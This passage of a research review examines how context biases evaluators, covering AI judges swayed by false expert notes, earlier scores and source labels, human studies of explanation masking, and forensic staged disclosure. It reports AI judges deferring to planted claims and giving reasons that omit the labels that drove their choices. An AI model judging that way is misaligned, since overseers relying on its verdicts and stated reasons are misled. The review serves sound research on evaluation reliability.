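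Notes claiming failure generally overturned more correct verdicts than notes claiming success. They overturned 61% compared with 34% for the database tasks, and 53% compared with 14% for web research. The software bugs were the only exception, at 21% compared with 36%. Brown and colleagues suggest that a judge may find it hard to dismiss a passing test, but also that it may have seen these widely used problems in training.

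### What a warning can do

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet 4.6: a line in the prompt warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable, a checklist with mandatory evidence for every requirement, written lessons drawn from the judge's past mistakes, and a second pass that threw out any "fail" verdict without a specific observed failure.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned (%) | Wrong verdicts corrected (%) |
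|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 30 |
| Warning | 5 | 12 |
| Checklist | 16 | 19 |
| Written lessons | 8 | 13 |
| Second pass | 16 | 29 |

Brown and colleagues stress that the remedies that prevented the most harm also removed the most benefit. The warning still looks worthwhile on these figures, because judges usually start with more correct verdicts than wrong ones. If 750 of 1,000 verdicts are correct and a note contradicts each of the 1,000, the warning saves about 98 correct verdicts and loses about 45 corrections. Many of the lost corrections would have been luck, since the researchers classified only a third of the helpful reversals by all four judges as the result of better investigation. However, they wrote the warning and the lessons knowing what kind of note the judge would face, so the remedies might be less effective against an unexpected kind.

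AI judges don't accept every false statement they are given. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) had eight models act as court judges and planted an error in a lawyer's submission. The error reached only 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%). Stating the judge's duty in the prompt raised the share of rulings that openly corrected the error from 9% to 25%. The models may have recalled the real cases instead of checking the record. They may also have found a lawyer's claim easier to reject than an expert's verdict on the question they had to decide.

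### Earlier scores and source labels

Some systems send a text back for revision until a judge accepts it, and an earlier score may stay in the prompt just because nobody removed it. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, studied the effect of earlier scores with 20 texts, eight judges and 192,000 calls. The judges scored each text from 0 to 5 and accepted it at 4 or above. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a random earlier score below 4.

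Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores in this condition than when the prompt had no such information. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 points on average and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, which cut the share of texts they accepted by 22 and 14 percentage points. The prompt also included the attempt number, so the earlier score may not account for the whole drop.

Kapetanovic and colleagues looked more closely at GPT-4.1's scores for one piece of creative writing. When the model was shown no earlier score, there was a 93% probability that its own score would start with a 5. When it was shown one, its score was almost certain to start with a 4, and it hardly mattered whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. So, at least for this text, the model did not average the earlier score with its own.

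They also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 marketing messages that people had sorted into three categories for a compliance system. An older model had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it did not see the old label, and 11.3% when it did. For the other 219, the researchers supplied a wrong label, and GPT-4.1 adopted it in 17 of the 167 cases that it had labelled correctly without it. A warning to disregard such information reduced this to 7 of 163. But the same warning did not help with scores for one summary, where the earlier score lowered the new one by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.63.

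A label saying who produced the work can also change a score. To prevent writing style from revealing the source, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, then had the same models rate the selections from 1 to 7. When the selections were unlabelled, they found no general preference for a model's own work after accounting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges.

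They then matched selections that a judge had rated about equally and added a label. These were the average ratings:

| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed ratings by about 0.4 points, while the true source had almost no effect. All ten judges gave higher ratings to selections labelled as their own. These selections have no correct rating, and the effect might be smaller where a judge can check the work.

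A judge's stated reasons may not mention a label that influenced its choice. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better of two answers and give a reason. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when the prompt attributed it to an expert and the second to an unknown source, and 44% of the time with the labels swapped. Labelling the answers as new or old produced a 30-point difference. Each figure comes from 100 pairs, so the study's smaller differences could be chance, but these two are large. Neither judge mentioned the labels in any condition, and the reasons they gave were about qualities such as clarity and completeness.

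That makes Brown and colleagues' classification of failures less certain, because it relies on what the judges wrote. A judge that openly defers to an expert is easy to classify, but one that defers without saying so and then finds a fault to justify its verdict may appear to have read the evidence differently.

### Fluent reasoning and overlooked errors

An explanation can work like an earlier verdict, because it argues that the answer is right. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had judges decide whether answers were correct, with or without seeing the reasoning that the answering model had written first. They used 500 questions from each of two factual and two mathematics datasets.

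The table shows results for one set of factual questions, recalculated from the published figures. Sensitivity is the signal detection measure used in the human studies of error-spotting. Each arrow goes from the result when judges did not see the reasoning to the result when they did.

| Answers from | Judge | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
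| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 84 → 96 | 50 → 86 | 1.0 → 0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | 89 → 83 | 30 → 29 | 1.7 → 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91 → 56 | 29 → 8 | 1.9 → 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | 94 → 97 | 17 → 87 | 2.5 → 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92 → 78 | 12 → 63 | 2.6 → 0.4 |

Reasoning from DeepSeek-V3.1, the strongest of the answering models, misled even the strong judges. The share of verdicts that matched the truth fell from 88.0% to 51.6% for GPT-4o and from 90.0% to 55.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

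Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can sometimes use reasoning as evidence, citing improvements on answers from Qwen3-8B, a much weaker model. Claude's accuracy on these answers rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but its sensitivity did not increase. Its accuracy rose because it became stricter and 77% of the answers were wrong. These judges had to give a verdict immediately, without writing any analysis of their own, and judges that can reason first might do better.

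How smoothly the text read also affected the judges' verdicts. When the researchers inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as how many bones a human skeleton has, at the start of the reasoning, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%. Putting the same statements at the end reduced it only to 39.2%. Irrelevant facts don't make an answer less likely to be true, though they may be a fair reason to doubt whatever wrote them.

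Conversely, a judge may overlook bad reasoning because it leads to an acceptable conclusion. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a proof that goes from the facts that a device was operational and a dispenser to the conclusion that it was "controlled", without citing the rule that connects them. A formal proof checker rejected the step, but the AI judges accepted it, apparently supplying the missing rule themselves.

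*RGDT-Bench* (2026) scores the completeness of a justification separately from the correctness of the answer. In a sample of 720 responses, human reviewers judged 380 justifications incomplete, and the automatic labels differed from theirs on 93 of the 720. Neither result shows that knowing the right answer caused a judge to miss a flaw. To test that, researchers would have to give the same flawed reasoning to judges with and without the answer.

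### From correct answers to faithful explanations

In most of these experiments, the judge decides whether an answer is correct or a task is complete. A reference answer may mislead a judge that has to decide instead whether an explanation is faithful. A judge told that the picture labelled "quill" shows a toaster could wrongly reject a faithful heat-map because it fits the wrong label, just as a person who recognises the toaster could.

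To judge faithfulness, a judge needs a record of what the classifier did, such as the results of an erasure test. It also has to accept, for the sake of the question, that the classifier said "quill". In Lee and colleagues' study, judges struggled to grade against an answer they believed was false, which suggests that some judges will find this difficult.

The percentages in Brown and colleagues' study don't transfer to explanations, but judges of explanations may give in the same way. The study's analysis of failures also covered more open-ended questions, including the quality of an agent's reasoning, for which there was no ground truth. Over-trust made up 46% of the harmful reversals on task success and 67 to 68% on the open-ended questions of robustness and how a program behaves when it runs, while hallucination fell from 33% to between 11% and 19%. Their explanation is that a judge has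 to invent something to contradict a checkable fact, but only has to reinterpret what it has seen on a matter of opinion. Faithfulness is usually harder to check than whether 200 records are in a database, so a judge of explanations could easily reinterpret what it has seen.

Researchers could use González and colleagues' last-word model to test directly whether seeing an answer or an earlier verdict distorts AI judges' verdicts, because they know the model's rule and could score every verdict as right or wrong. They could show judges one explanation that states the rule, another that gives a sensible but false reason, and a record of the model's answers to other questions. Some judges would also see the right answer, and others would see a note praising the false explanation.

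## Hiding the task, the answer and the source

To keep information from swaying an evaluator, researchers can hide what the model is for (task masking), the correct output (answer masking), or which model or method produced an explanation (source masking). Each kind of masking removes a different bias, but may also hide something the evaluator needs.

### Neutral names and invented subjects

The easiest way to mask a task is to rename the labels, for example by calling a classifier's outputs "A" and "B" instead of "positive" and "negative". This fails when the input reveals the task. Anyone who reads ten film reviews sorted into A and B will soon notice that one group is favourable. Renaming works better for data that mean little by themselves, such as columns of numbers, but it also leaves people with no grounds for disagreeing with the model. In Chen, Feng and colleagues' income experiment,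 hiding the feature names made participants agree with the model more often.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) used made-up subject matter in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They told crowd workers that a machine-learning system had studied a group of aliens and learned which foods each one liked in which settings, or which medicines suited its symptoms. The explanations were short lists of rules linking, for example, the weather and the alien's mood to dairy or vegetables. Every question was about a different alien, so participants could not carry over what they had learned about the last one. An on-screen dictionary listed which foods were grains and which drugs were antibiotics, so that everyone worked with the same concepts.

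Of 900 recruits, 367 met the inclusion criteria, mainly by passing practice questions. Adding newly defined terms to the rules slowed people by as much as 20 seconds, and making the rules longer slowed them by about 10. Neither change had a clear effect on accuracy. Twenty-one effects were statistically significant for food, medicine or both, and 19 of these clearly went in the same direction in both domains.

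Lage and colleagues see this consistency as a hopeful sign that there are general principles for designing explanations. But they deliberately gave the two topics parallel inputs, outputs and rules, so the agreement mainly shows that changing the vocabulary made little difference. It doesn't show how people would handle rules about a topic they know. The researchers also wrote the rules by hand, and participants could consult them throughout. The experiment therefore measured how easily people can follow an explanation, and could not show whether they would accept an unfaithful one.

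### Real tasks that people find hard

Researchers who want to study a real model can choose a task where human intuition helps little. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* used two classifiers that sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake. People get about 60% of these right, while the classifiers scored 88% and 90%. Participants knew the task, but this did not help them much.

Explanations did not help these participants predict the classifier's outputs, but one kind did help them with a second task, editing reviews to lower its confidence. For the stronger classifier, people who had practised without explanations reversed 12.4% of its outputs in the test phase. Practising with highlights from LIME or integrated gradients made no reliable difference. Another group practised with highlights and a list of telling words, both taken from a simpler model trained to copy the classifier, and reversed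 31.6%. This group had learned something useful about the classifier that the prediction test did not detect.

The researchers argue that because people do badly at this task, they have no preconceptions that could interfere. That doesn't follow, because someone may be wrongly certain that gushing reviews are fake, and that belief could still influence their predictions. Asking participants for their own verdict on each review would show whether such beliefs had an effect.

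Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) combined several safeguards in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Participants studied pictures with a classifier's labels, then predicted its labels for new pictures. They never saw the correct labels, and the heat-maps disappeared during the test so they could not give away the classifier's output. Each person took part in only one condition. One group saw sham heat-maps, which marked the eye-catching parts of a picture and were unrelated to the classifier.

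The experiment used three pairs of categories. One classifier told huskies from wolves by the image backgrounds, and another distinguished two plant families with similarly shaped leaves. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The researchers balanced right and wrong outputs for the animals, but for the leaves they relied on participants not knowing botany.

The scores below are participants' accuracy after practice with a heat-map, divided by accuracy after practice without one, summarised over three sessions. A score of 1 means the heat-map made no difference, and asterisks mark methods that were significantly better than no explanation.

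| Heat-map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sham | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| GradCAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The sham maps rule out the possibility that the gains came from people paying closer attention when shown any heat-map. Using unfamiliar categories removes the influence of prior knowledge, but the leaf results show that people can still learn from the pictures. Without any heat-maps, participants correctly predicted 70% of the classifier's labels in the first session and 79% in the third.

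### A simulated classifier

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* describes an experiment in which participants had no relevant knowledge. The researchers generated jagged lines of 200 points, each containing either a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B). This feature was 30 points wide and could be anywhere on the line. Random bumps of similar size made it hard to spot, and the axes had no labels. The simulated AI always gave the true class, so the researchers knew exactly what a correct heat-map should mark.

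One group saw the heat-map in the right place. For three others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85, 70 or 55% of the highlighted area covered the peak or valley. Even a fully correct map showed only where to look, so participants still had to work out that a peak meant A. The 200 participants, all with university degrees, predicted the AI's answer for 20 lines with feedback and then for 20 more without it. Guessing would score 50%. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

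| Correctness of heat-map | Participants | Test outputs predicted (%) | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5 | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, since the true difference could be anywhere from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. The researchers suggest that there is a threshold, because lowering correctness from 70% to 55% did not meaningfully change accuracy. However, people with the 70% maps were already within five points of guessing, so their accuracy had almost no room to fall. The two earlier drops, of 6.6 and 8.1 points, fit a steady decline as well as they fit a threshold.

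The averages don't show the split among people who saw fully correct maps. Twenty-three of them predicted at least 16 of the 20 outputs, while many of the others did little better than chance. Only 12 of those 23 could name the right pattern, while 9 described a wrong one and 2 gave none. These 11 may have learned to use the heat-map without understanding the rule, or may have understood it without being able to put it into words. Conversely, in the 85% group, 9 of the 17 people who named the right pattern predicted fewer than 16 outputs, although an answer could count as right if it briefly mentioned "peaks".

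People's sense of understanding fell much less than their accuracy. With fully correct maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. This fell to 40% with the 70% maps and 37% with the 55% maps, although both groups were close to guessing. Ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the maps were fully correct, but otherwise there was mostly almost no correlation. So removing prior knowledge did not make ratings trustworthy.

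### Whether results from artificial tasks transfer

Colin and colleagues' results are a reason not to generalise from any single task. Plain gradients were among the least useful methods for huskies and wolves but among the best for leaves, and no method helped with the foxes. If rankings change this much across three sets of photographs, a ranking based on alien recipes or jagged lines is a poor guide to which method would work best for medical records.

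The time-series experiment also left out faithful explanations of wrong outputs, the case in which prior knowledge causes the most trouble. Its AI was never wrong, so a correct explanation was always right about both the AI and the task. The researchers propose varying the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately in future work.

They also argue that if explanations can't help people predict a model in a controlled setting, they are unlikely to improve decisions in practice. This is reasonable for an explanation that contains everything a person needs, but less convincing for highlighted words, which people may need task knowledge to interpret. An expert might also notice that a heatmap was slightly out of place and correct for it. Failure on an artificial task may therefore mean only that the explanation depends on knowledge the researchers removed.

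Artificial tasks are more useful for testing the evaluation itself. If a researcher makes some explanations worse by a known amount and the evaluators' scores don't change, those scores are unlikely to reflect smaller differences between real methods.

### Explanations that give away the answer

Hiding the correct answer from evaluators removes the best way to catch wrong outputs, and it works only if the questions are too hard for evaluators to answer on their own.

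Hiding information can also make people or models work harder. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Rewards*, had a language model write reasoning about which of two items matched a query. A model that knows the right match can justify that choice without working it out, so they shuffled the items, withheld the answer, and discarded reasoning that led to the wrong choice.

An explanation can undo answer masking by stating its conclusion. If it reads "the reviewer loved the film", a person can predict the label "positive" without reading the review. When the model is usually right, that person has probably also learned the right answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, call this leakage. They don't regard it as a fault, since a good explanation usually points to its conclusion. They estimate that about 85% of human-written explanations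 for a set of commonsense questions leaked the answer, as did 97% of those for a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

One remedy is to hide explanations during the test, as Colin and colleagues did. Another is to keep them and adjust the score. For each item, a person or a language model predicts the output from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If the explanation alone is enough, it counts as leaking. The gain for an item is:

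gain = (1 if the prediction from both is right, otherwise 0) − (1 if the prediction from the input alone is right, otherwise 0)

The leakage-adjusted score averages the gain within each group, then gives the two groups equal weight:

LAS = ½ × (average gain for leaking explanations + average gain for non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. Accuracy rises from 75% to 95% for the leaking explanations, a gain of 20 points, and falls from 50% to 40% for the other 20, a loss of 10 points. The plain average is a gain of 14 points because most of the explanations leak. The adjusted score counts both groups equally, so it is only (20 − 10) ÷ 2 = 5 points.

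The correction can change the verdict on a method. One method that Hase and colleagues tested on the sentence task led to correct predictions 93.7% of the time, but its adjusted score was −15.8 points because its explanations tended to mislead when they did not leak the answer. Human explanations led to correct predictions 98.4% of the time and scored +4.3.

Hase and colleagues also collected 902 crowd ratings of explanations. Leakage predicted these ratings better than the other measures of how well an explanation supported prediction. On a five-point scale, leaking explanations averaged 3.21 on the sentence task, compared with 3.02 for the others, and 2.58 on the commonsense questions, compared with 2.44. The adjusted score had little relation to the ratings. Raters may partly be rewarding explanations for making the conclusion obvious.

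The adjusted score has its own problems, and a high score does not establish that explanations are faithful. When 97% of explanations leak, the remaining 3% determine half of the score, so a few odd cases can change it a lot. Hase and colleagues also used a language model to make most of the predictions. When three of them made the predictions themselves for 600 items, their item-by-item gains correlated with the language model's at only 0.29.

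### Hiding where an explanation came from

Source masking is easy to arrange and has become common. Hase and colleagues shuffled explanations from four models and from people, then showed them to raters without naming the sources. In *Deep Academic Survey* (2026), the researchers removed method names and file identifiers from computer-written literature surveys before experts ranked them. They labelled the surveys A, B and C, and changed which method each letter stood for from topic to topic.

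Kang (2026), in *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking*, gives a formal definition of what the mask should achieve. In simplified form, it is:

P(score | submitted work, method, earlier results) = P(score | submitted work)

Once we know what was submitted, knowing which method produced it should not help us predict the score. Removing names may satisfy this condition and still leave evaluators biased. If they recognise a model by its phrasing and give it a higher score because they like that model, the score still depends only on the submitted text. Kang describes the anonymous side-by-side comparisons on large evaluation platforms as partial blinding.

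Masking the source does little harm when the aim is to judge an explanation by its content. But it hides the source's past accuracy, which is useful evidence for someone deciding whether to rely on an output.

Researchers who hide the source often leave the right answer visible. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had nine models describe short films of moving triangles. Three AI judges scored how much intention each description attributed to the triangles, and how well it fitted the film. The judges did not know which model had written a description, but they saw the type of film and a one-sentence summary of its plot. They needed the plot to judge fit, but knowing that one triangle was supposed to be coaxing the other could also lead a judge to find that meaning in a vague description.

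### Isolating the effect of knowing the answer

If ratings change when the answer is hidden, that does not show that knowing the answer makes evaluators worse at judging explanations, because they may rate every explanation more generously when they know the output is right. A better experiment has four groups. Two see real explanations and two see shams, and within each pair, one group knows the right answers and the other does not.

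Here is an example with invented numbers. The groups rate explanations of correct outputs from 0 to 100:

| | Real explanation | Sham explanation | Real minus sham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer masked | 62 | 50 | 12 |
| Answer disclosed | 74 | 71 | 3 |

The effect of disclosure on the evaluators' ability to tell real from sham is the difference between the two gaps:

(74 − 71) − (62 − 50) = 3 − 12 = −9

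Disclosing the answer raised the ratings of real explanations by 12 points and those of shams by 21, and the evaluators could barely tell the two apart. Without the shams, researchers might conclude from the 12-point rise that evaluators appreciate explanations more when they know the answer.

The result depends on the choice of sham. If the shams highlight random words and the real explanations highlight sensible ones, disclosure might widen the gap between their ratings, because evaluators who know the answer can more easily see which words support it. They would then be rewarding plausibility. It is better to use shams that highlight equally sensible words the model did not rely on, so that a preference for real explanations can't come from plausibility alone. Researchers should also analyse right and wrong outputs separately, because disclosure may raise ratings for the right ones and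 lower them for the wrong ones, and the two effects could cancel out.

The experiment needs many participants. If each person gives one rating and the ratings have a standard deviation of 20, the difference of −9 has a 95% margin of error of about 7.8 points with 100 people in each group. With 50 people in each group, the margin is about 11, so the difference could be due to chance. Colin and colleagues ran half of this design, comparing real and sham heat-maps while keeping the right answers hidden.

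### Checking that a mask worked

Researchers can check a mask by asking evaluators to guess what was hidden. Clinical trials use the same method to find out whether patients could tell a drug from a placebo. A common measure is the blinding index that the statistician Heejung Bang and two colleagues proposed in 2004. In its simplest form, it is calculated separately for each group:

blinding index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ number of people asked

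People who answer "don't know" count towards the total number asked, but not towards the correct or wrong guesses. An index of 1 means everyone guessed correctly, 0 is what random guessing would give, and −1 means everyone guessed wrong.

Suppose 40 people see real explanations, and 22 guess "real", 10 guess "sham" and 8 don't know. The index is (22 − 10) ÷ 40 = 0.30, which on its own suggests a leak. Another 40 people see shams, and 20 guess "real", 12 guess "sham" and 8 don't know, so their index is (12 − 20) ÷ 40 = −0.20. Both groups tended to guess "real", so the guesses had little to do with whether the explanations were real. If 26 people in the sham group had guessed "sham" and 8 had guessed "real", that group's index would be 0.45, and the masking would have failed.

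The best time to ask evaluators to guess which explanations were real is after the main judgements, because the question itself may make them suspicious. Even then, a correct guess does not prove that something revealed the source. An evaluator may conclude that an explanation was real because it helped her predict the model, as a good explanation should.

Reading the material before the study can reveal leaks. In *Everything but the Software* (2026), random identifiers hid which model and development method had produced a piece of software, but the packet the researchers inspected still included an earlier passing result and its label, which could anchor the judge's verdict. The researchers also warn that patterns in the software's performance and output may suggest its source. In *From Checker to Forecaster* (2026), the researchers removed company names, web addresses and investors from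 descriptions of companies, but acknowledge that distinctive facts may still identify a company. They also had a judge score companies with their identities visible to see whether the names made a difference.

Sometimes the question makes masking impossible. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a clinician checked 70 items from a study of AI-written clinical notes. Six items asked whether the study had rightly rejected a pair, which revealed the study's verdict.

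Researchers who discover a leak after scoring can remove the leaked information and score the same material again. Zhang and colleagues found that their AI judges' instructions included an expected range of scores for each film, based on how people had described it. They deleted the range and had the same judges rescore the same descriptions. For films that showed one triangle persuading or deceiving the other, the average intention score fell from 2.46 to 2.31 on a scale from 0 to 5. Typical adults average 4.3, so the models still attributed too little intention. Both versions of the instructions included the film type and plot summary, so the comparison does not show how much those affected the scores.

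## Revealing information in stages: evidence from forensic science and medicine

Masking works only for information that an evaluator can do without. A fingerprint examiner has to see the suspect's print to compare it with the one from the crime scene. Similarly, an evaluator looking for a model's mistakes may need the right answer at some point, but researchers can control when she sees it. Forensic scientists have worked out in some detail a method called staged disclosure, in which the evaluator records a judgement before receiving each new piece of information.

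### Working from the evidence to the suspect

After the Madrid train bombings, senior FBI examiners declared with "100%" certainty that a fingerprint found at the scene belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, but they were wrong. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, list several ways bias could have affected the examiners' judgement. The examiners studied the print from the scene side by side with Mayfield's, which a database search had picked out as similar. They knew that he was on an FBI watch list, and the colleagues who checked the match knew the first examiner's conclusion. An official review found that the side-by-side comparison had probably encouraged circular reasoning, in which an examiner sees features in a smudged print because she has just seen them in a clear one.

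A procedure called sequential unmasking, proposed in 2008, requires examiners to analyse the print from the scene before they see the suspect's. Afterwards they may change their analysis as much as they like, provided they document the changes. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, a letter they wrote with four other researchers, object that documenting a biased change only makes it easier to notice. They propose a stricter version, linear sequential unmasking:

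1. The examiner studies the print from the scene alone and records what she finds.
2. She records how confident she is in her findings, for example by marking certain ones green and questionable ones red.
3. She sees the suspect's print and compares the two.
4. She may revise her first analysis within set limits, and documents every change.

The letter suggests several limits. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add features but not delete any. It could also base the limit on the examiner's confidence, letting her revise features she had marked as doubtful fairly freely. If she wanted to change a feature she had called certain, the laboratory could require a blind review by a colleague or forbid the change. If she had marked many features as doubtful, several examiners could analyse the print independently and agree on a reading before any of them saw the suspect's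 print.

Dror and colleagues want examiners to have some freedom to revise their findings because the suspect's print can alert them to a real oversight. A strict limit on revisions would protect the unbiased findings but also leave such oversights uncorrected. They propose these limits without testing them, so their letter gives no evidence of where the best balance lies.

### Deciding what comes first

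Linear sequential unmasking suits comparisons between two samples. In 2021, Itiel Dror and Jeff Kukucka expanded it to cover other forensic decisions, such as a pathologist's. The expanded version orders information by its biasing power (how strongly it pushes the examiner towards a conclusion), its objectivity (how little its meaning varies from one person to another) and its relevance (how essential it is to the task). Examiners start with the most relevant, most objective and least biasing information, and ideally never see anything irrelevant.

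Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned the criteria into a worksheet and rated common kinds of information on the basis of earlier experiments. They reversed two of the scales, so that a high number is a warning in every column:

| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Suspect's sample | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Rankings from a fingerprint database | 4 | 4 | 3 |
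| Another examiner's decision | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Answer known to a dog handler in a test | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The first five rows give a clear order, with the sample from the scene first and the confession left out. The last row comes from experiments on handlers of detection dogs who knew, or thought they knew, where the target was. Such information is objective and relevant, which is a reason to show it early, but it is also strongly biasing, which is a reason to show it late. The same is largely true of the right answer to a model's task when an evaluator is looking for errors.

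Experts also disagree about how the criteria apply. In *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024) asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's statement about sexual abuse. The file contained a video of the police interview, its transcript and a statement by the suspect. Nineteen would read the transcript first, then watch the video and finish with the suspect's statement, while 16 would watch the video before reading the transcript. Supporters of starting with the video called it the original and most accurate record, and could cite the criterion of objectivity. Others worried that the child's visible emotions would sway them, and could cite the criterion of biasing power.

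### Dividing the work between people

An analyst can't easily screen out information she shouldn't see, because she has to look at it first. Some laboratories therefore give the job to a case manager. CSAFE, an American centre for research on forensic statistics, describes a case manager as someone who knows the full context and gives each analyst only what they need for a particular task. It also describes blind re-examination, in which a second examiner repeats the key judgements of a first examiner who knew the context.

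In the Mayfield case, the checks were of little use because the second examiners knew what they were supposed to confirm. Brown and colleagues' AI judges had the same problem, overturning correct verdicts after reading a false note from an expert. Knowing an earlier verdict doesn't always make people agree with it, though. In *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) gave 43 fingerprint specialists six comparisons. Some saw conclusions attributed to either a famous expert or an ordinary trained examiner, while a control group saw neither. Those who saw someone else's conclusions became more reluctant to declare a match, so their verdicts were still not independent of the earlier ones.

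A laboratory can also use an evidence line-up, which mixes the suspect's sample with several from people known to be innocent. A fingerprint examiner given only one print to compare may assume it belongs to the culprit. Kunkler and Roy (2023), in *Reducing the impact of cognitive bias in decision making*, note that studies have found less bias with line-ups. Researchers could similarly hide a model's real explanation among sham ones.

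Kunkler and Roy also point out that most of these arrangements need management approval and can take considerable resources. Outside the laboratory, a case manager may have little control over the information investigators receive. *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a review of research on crime scene examination, concludes that it is still unclear how investigators could follow the expanded procedure at a scene.

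### How strongly context affects experts

The best-known evidence that forensic experts need such protection comes from a study of five fingerprint experts, *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006). For each expert, the researchers selected a pair of prints that the expert had judged to be a match in real casework about five years earlier. A colleague then gave the expert that pair, saying it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. The experts were told to ignore this background and look only at the prints. They had agreed months earlier to take part in an unannounced test, but did not know that this was the test.

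Three of the five now called their own earlier match a definite non-match, and a fourth said there was too little information to decide. Two other experts who knew nothing about the study had confirmed that all five pairs matched.

Experts sometimes change their conclusions without any prompting, and the study had no group that saw the old prints again without the story. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite research in which fingerprint experts changed their conclusions 10% of the time when they saw the same prints twice. If that rate applied here, the chance of at least four changes among five experts would be about 1 in 2,000. The story therefore almost certainly had an effect, but five experts are too few to show how large it usually is. The 95% interval for the share of experts who would change their minds runs from about 28% to over 99%. The story was also unusually strong, because it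 gave the experts the answer.

Weaker context had a smaller effect. Dror and Charlton (2006), in *Why Experts Make Errors*, gave six experts fingerprints that they had judged before, some with biasing details such as a confession and some without. The experts changed their decision in 6 of 48 trials (12.5%), close to the rate at which they would contradict themselves without biasing details. Changes were most common when the comparison was difficult and the expert had extra information about the case.

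In a systematic review of 29 studies, information about the suspect or the crime influenced the conclusions of practitioners and trainees in 9 of 11 studies, and knowledge of an earlier decision did so in 4 of 4. Two of the 29 studies were too flawed to be useful. The results are strong evidence that context can sway forensic examiners, but they don't show how often it changes a verdict in ordinary casework. Studies that found no effect may also have been harder to publish.

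### Whether the order protects the final judgement

The case for staging rests mostly on evidence that context biases people. Far fewer experiments bear on whether staging removes that bias.

Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, tested it with 308 people, nearly all of them laypeople, who assessed how likely a fictitious rapist was to reoffend. Participants filled in part of a standard risk scale based on age and criminal record. The researchers then told everyone that the correct result was a below-average risk, and asked whether their own assessment would be the same, higher or lower. Some participants also read details that the scale does not use, such as the man's lack of empathy for his victim, before using the scale, and others read them afterwards.

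| When participants read the irrelevant details | Participants | Departed from the scale's result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 106 | 48 |
| Before using the scale | 99 | 76 |
| After using the scale | 103 | 72 |

Nearly all the departures were upwards. The irrelevant details clearly had an effect, and delaying them made little or no difference. The gap between 76% and 72% has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the delay could still have a modest benefit. Of the participants who saw the details and explained why they had raised the risk, about three quarters cited them, regardless of when they saw them.

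Kukucka and Quigley-McBride criticised the experiment, and Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) replied in a commentary, *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*. They accept that the expanded procedure would have excluded the irrelevant details, but say that psychologists who assess offenders have little guidance on which information to consider and probably often use irrelevant details in practice. They also agree that they tested only one part of the procedure. For example, they set no limit on how far participants could move from the scale's result.

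A more damaging criticism is that the researchers told all participants the correct score so that everyone would start from the same point. This removed one of the main potential benefits of staging, which is to stop irrelevant details from distorting the score itself. The experiment therefore shows that people with a sound first result may still abandon it when they learn something lurid.

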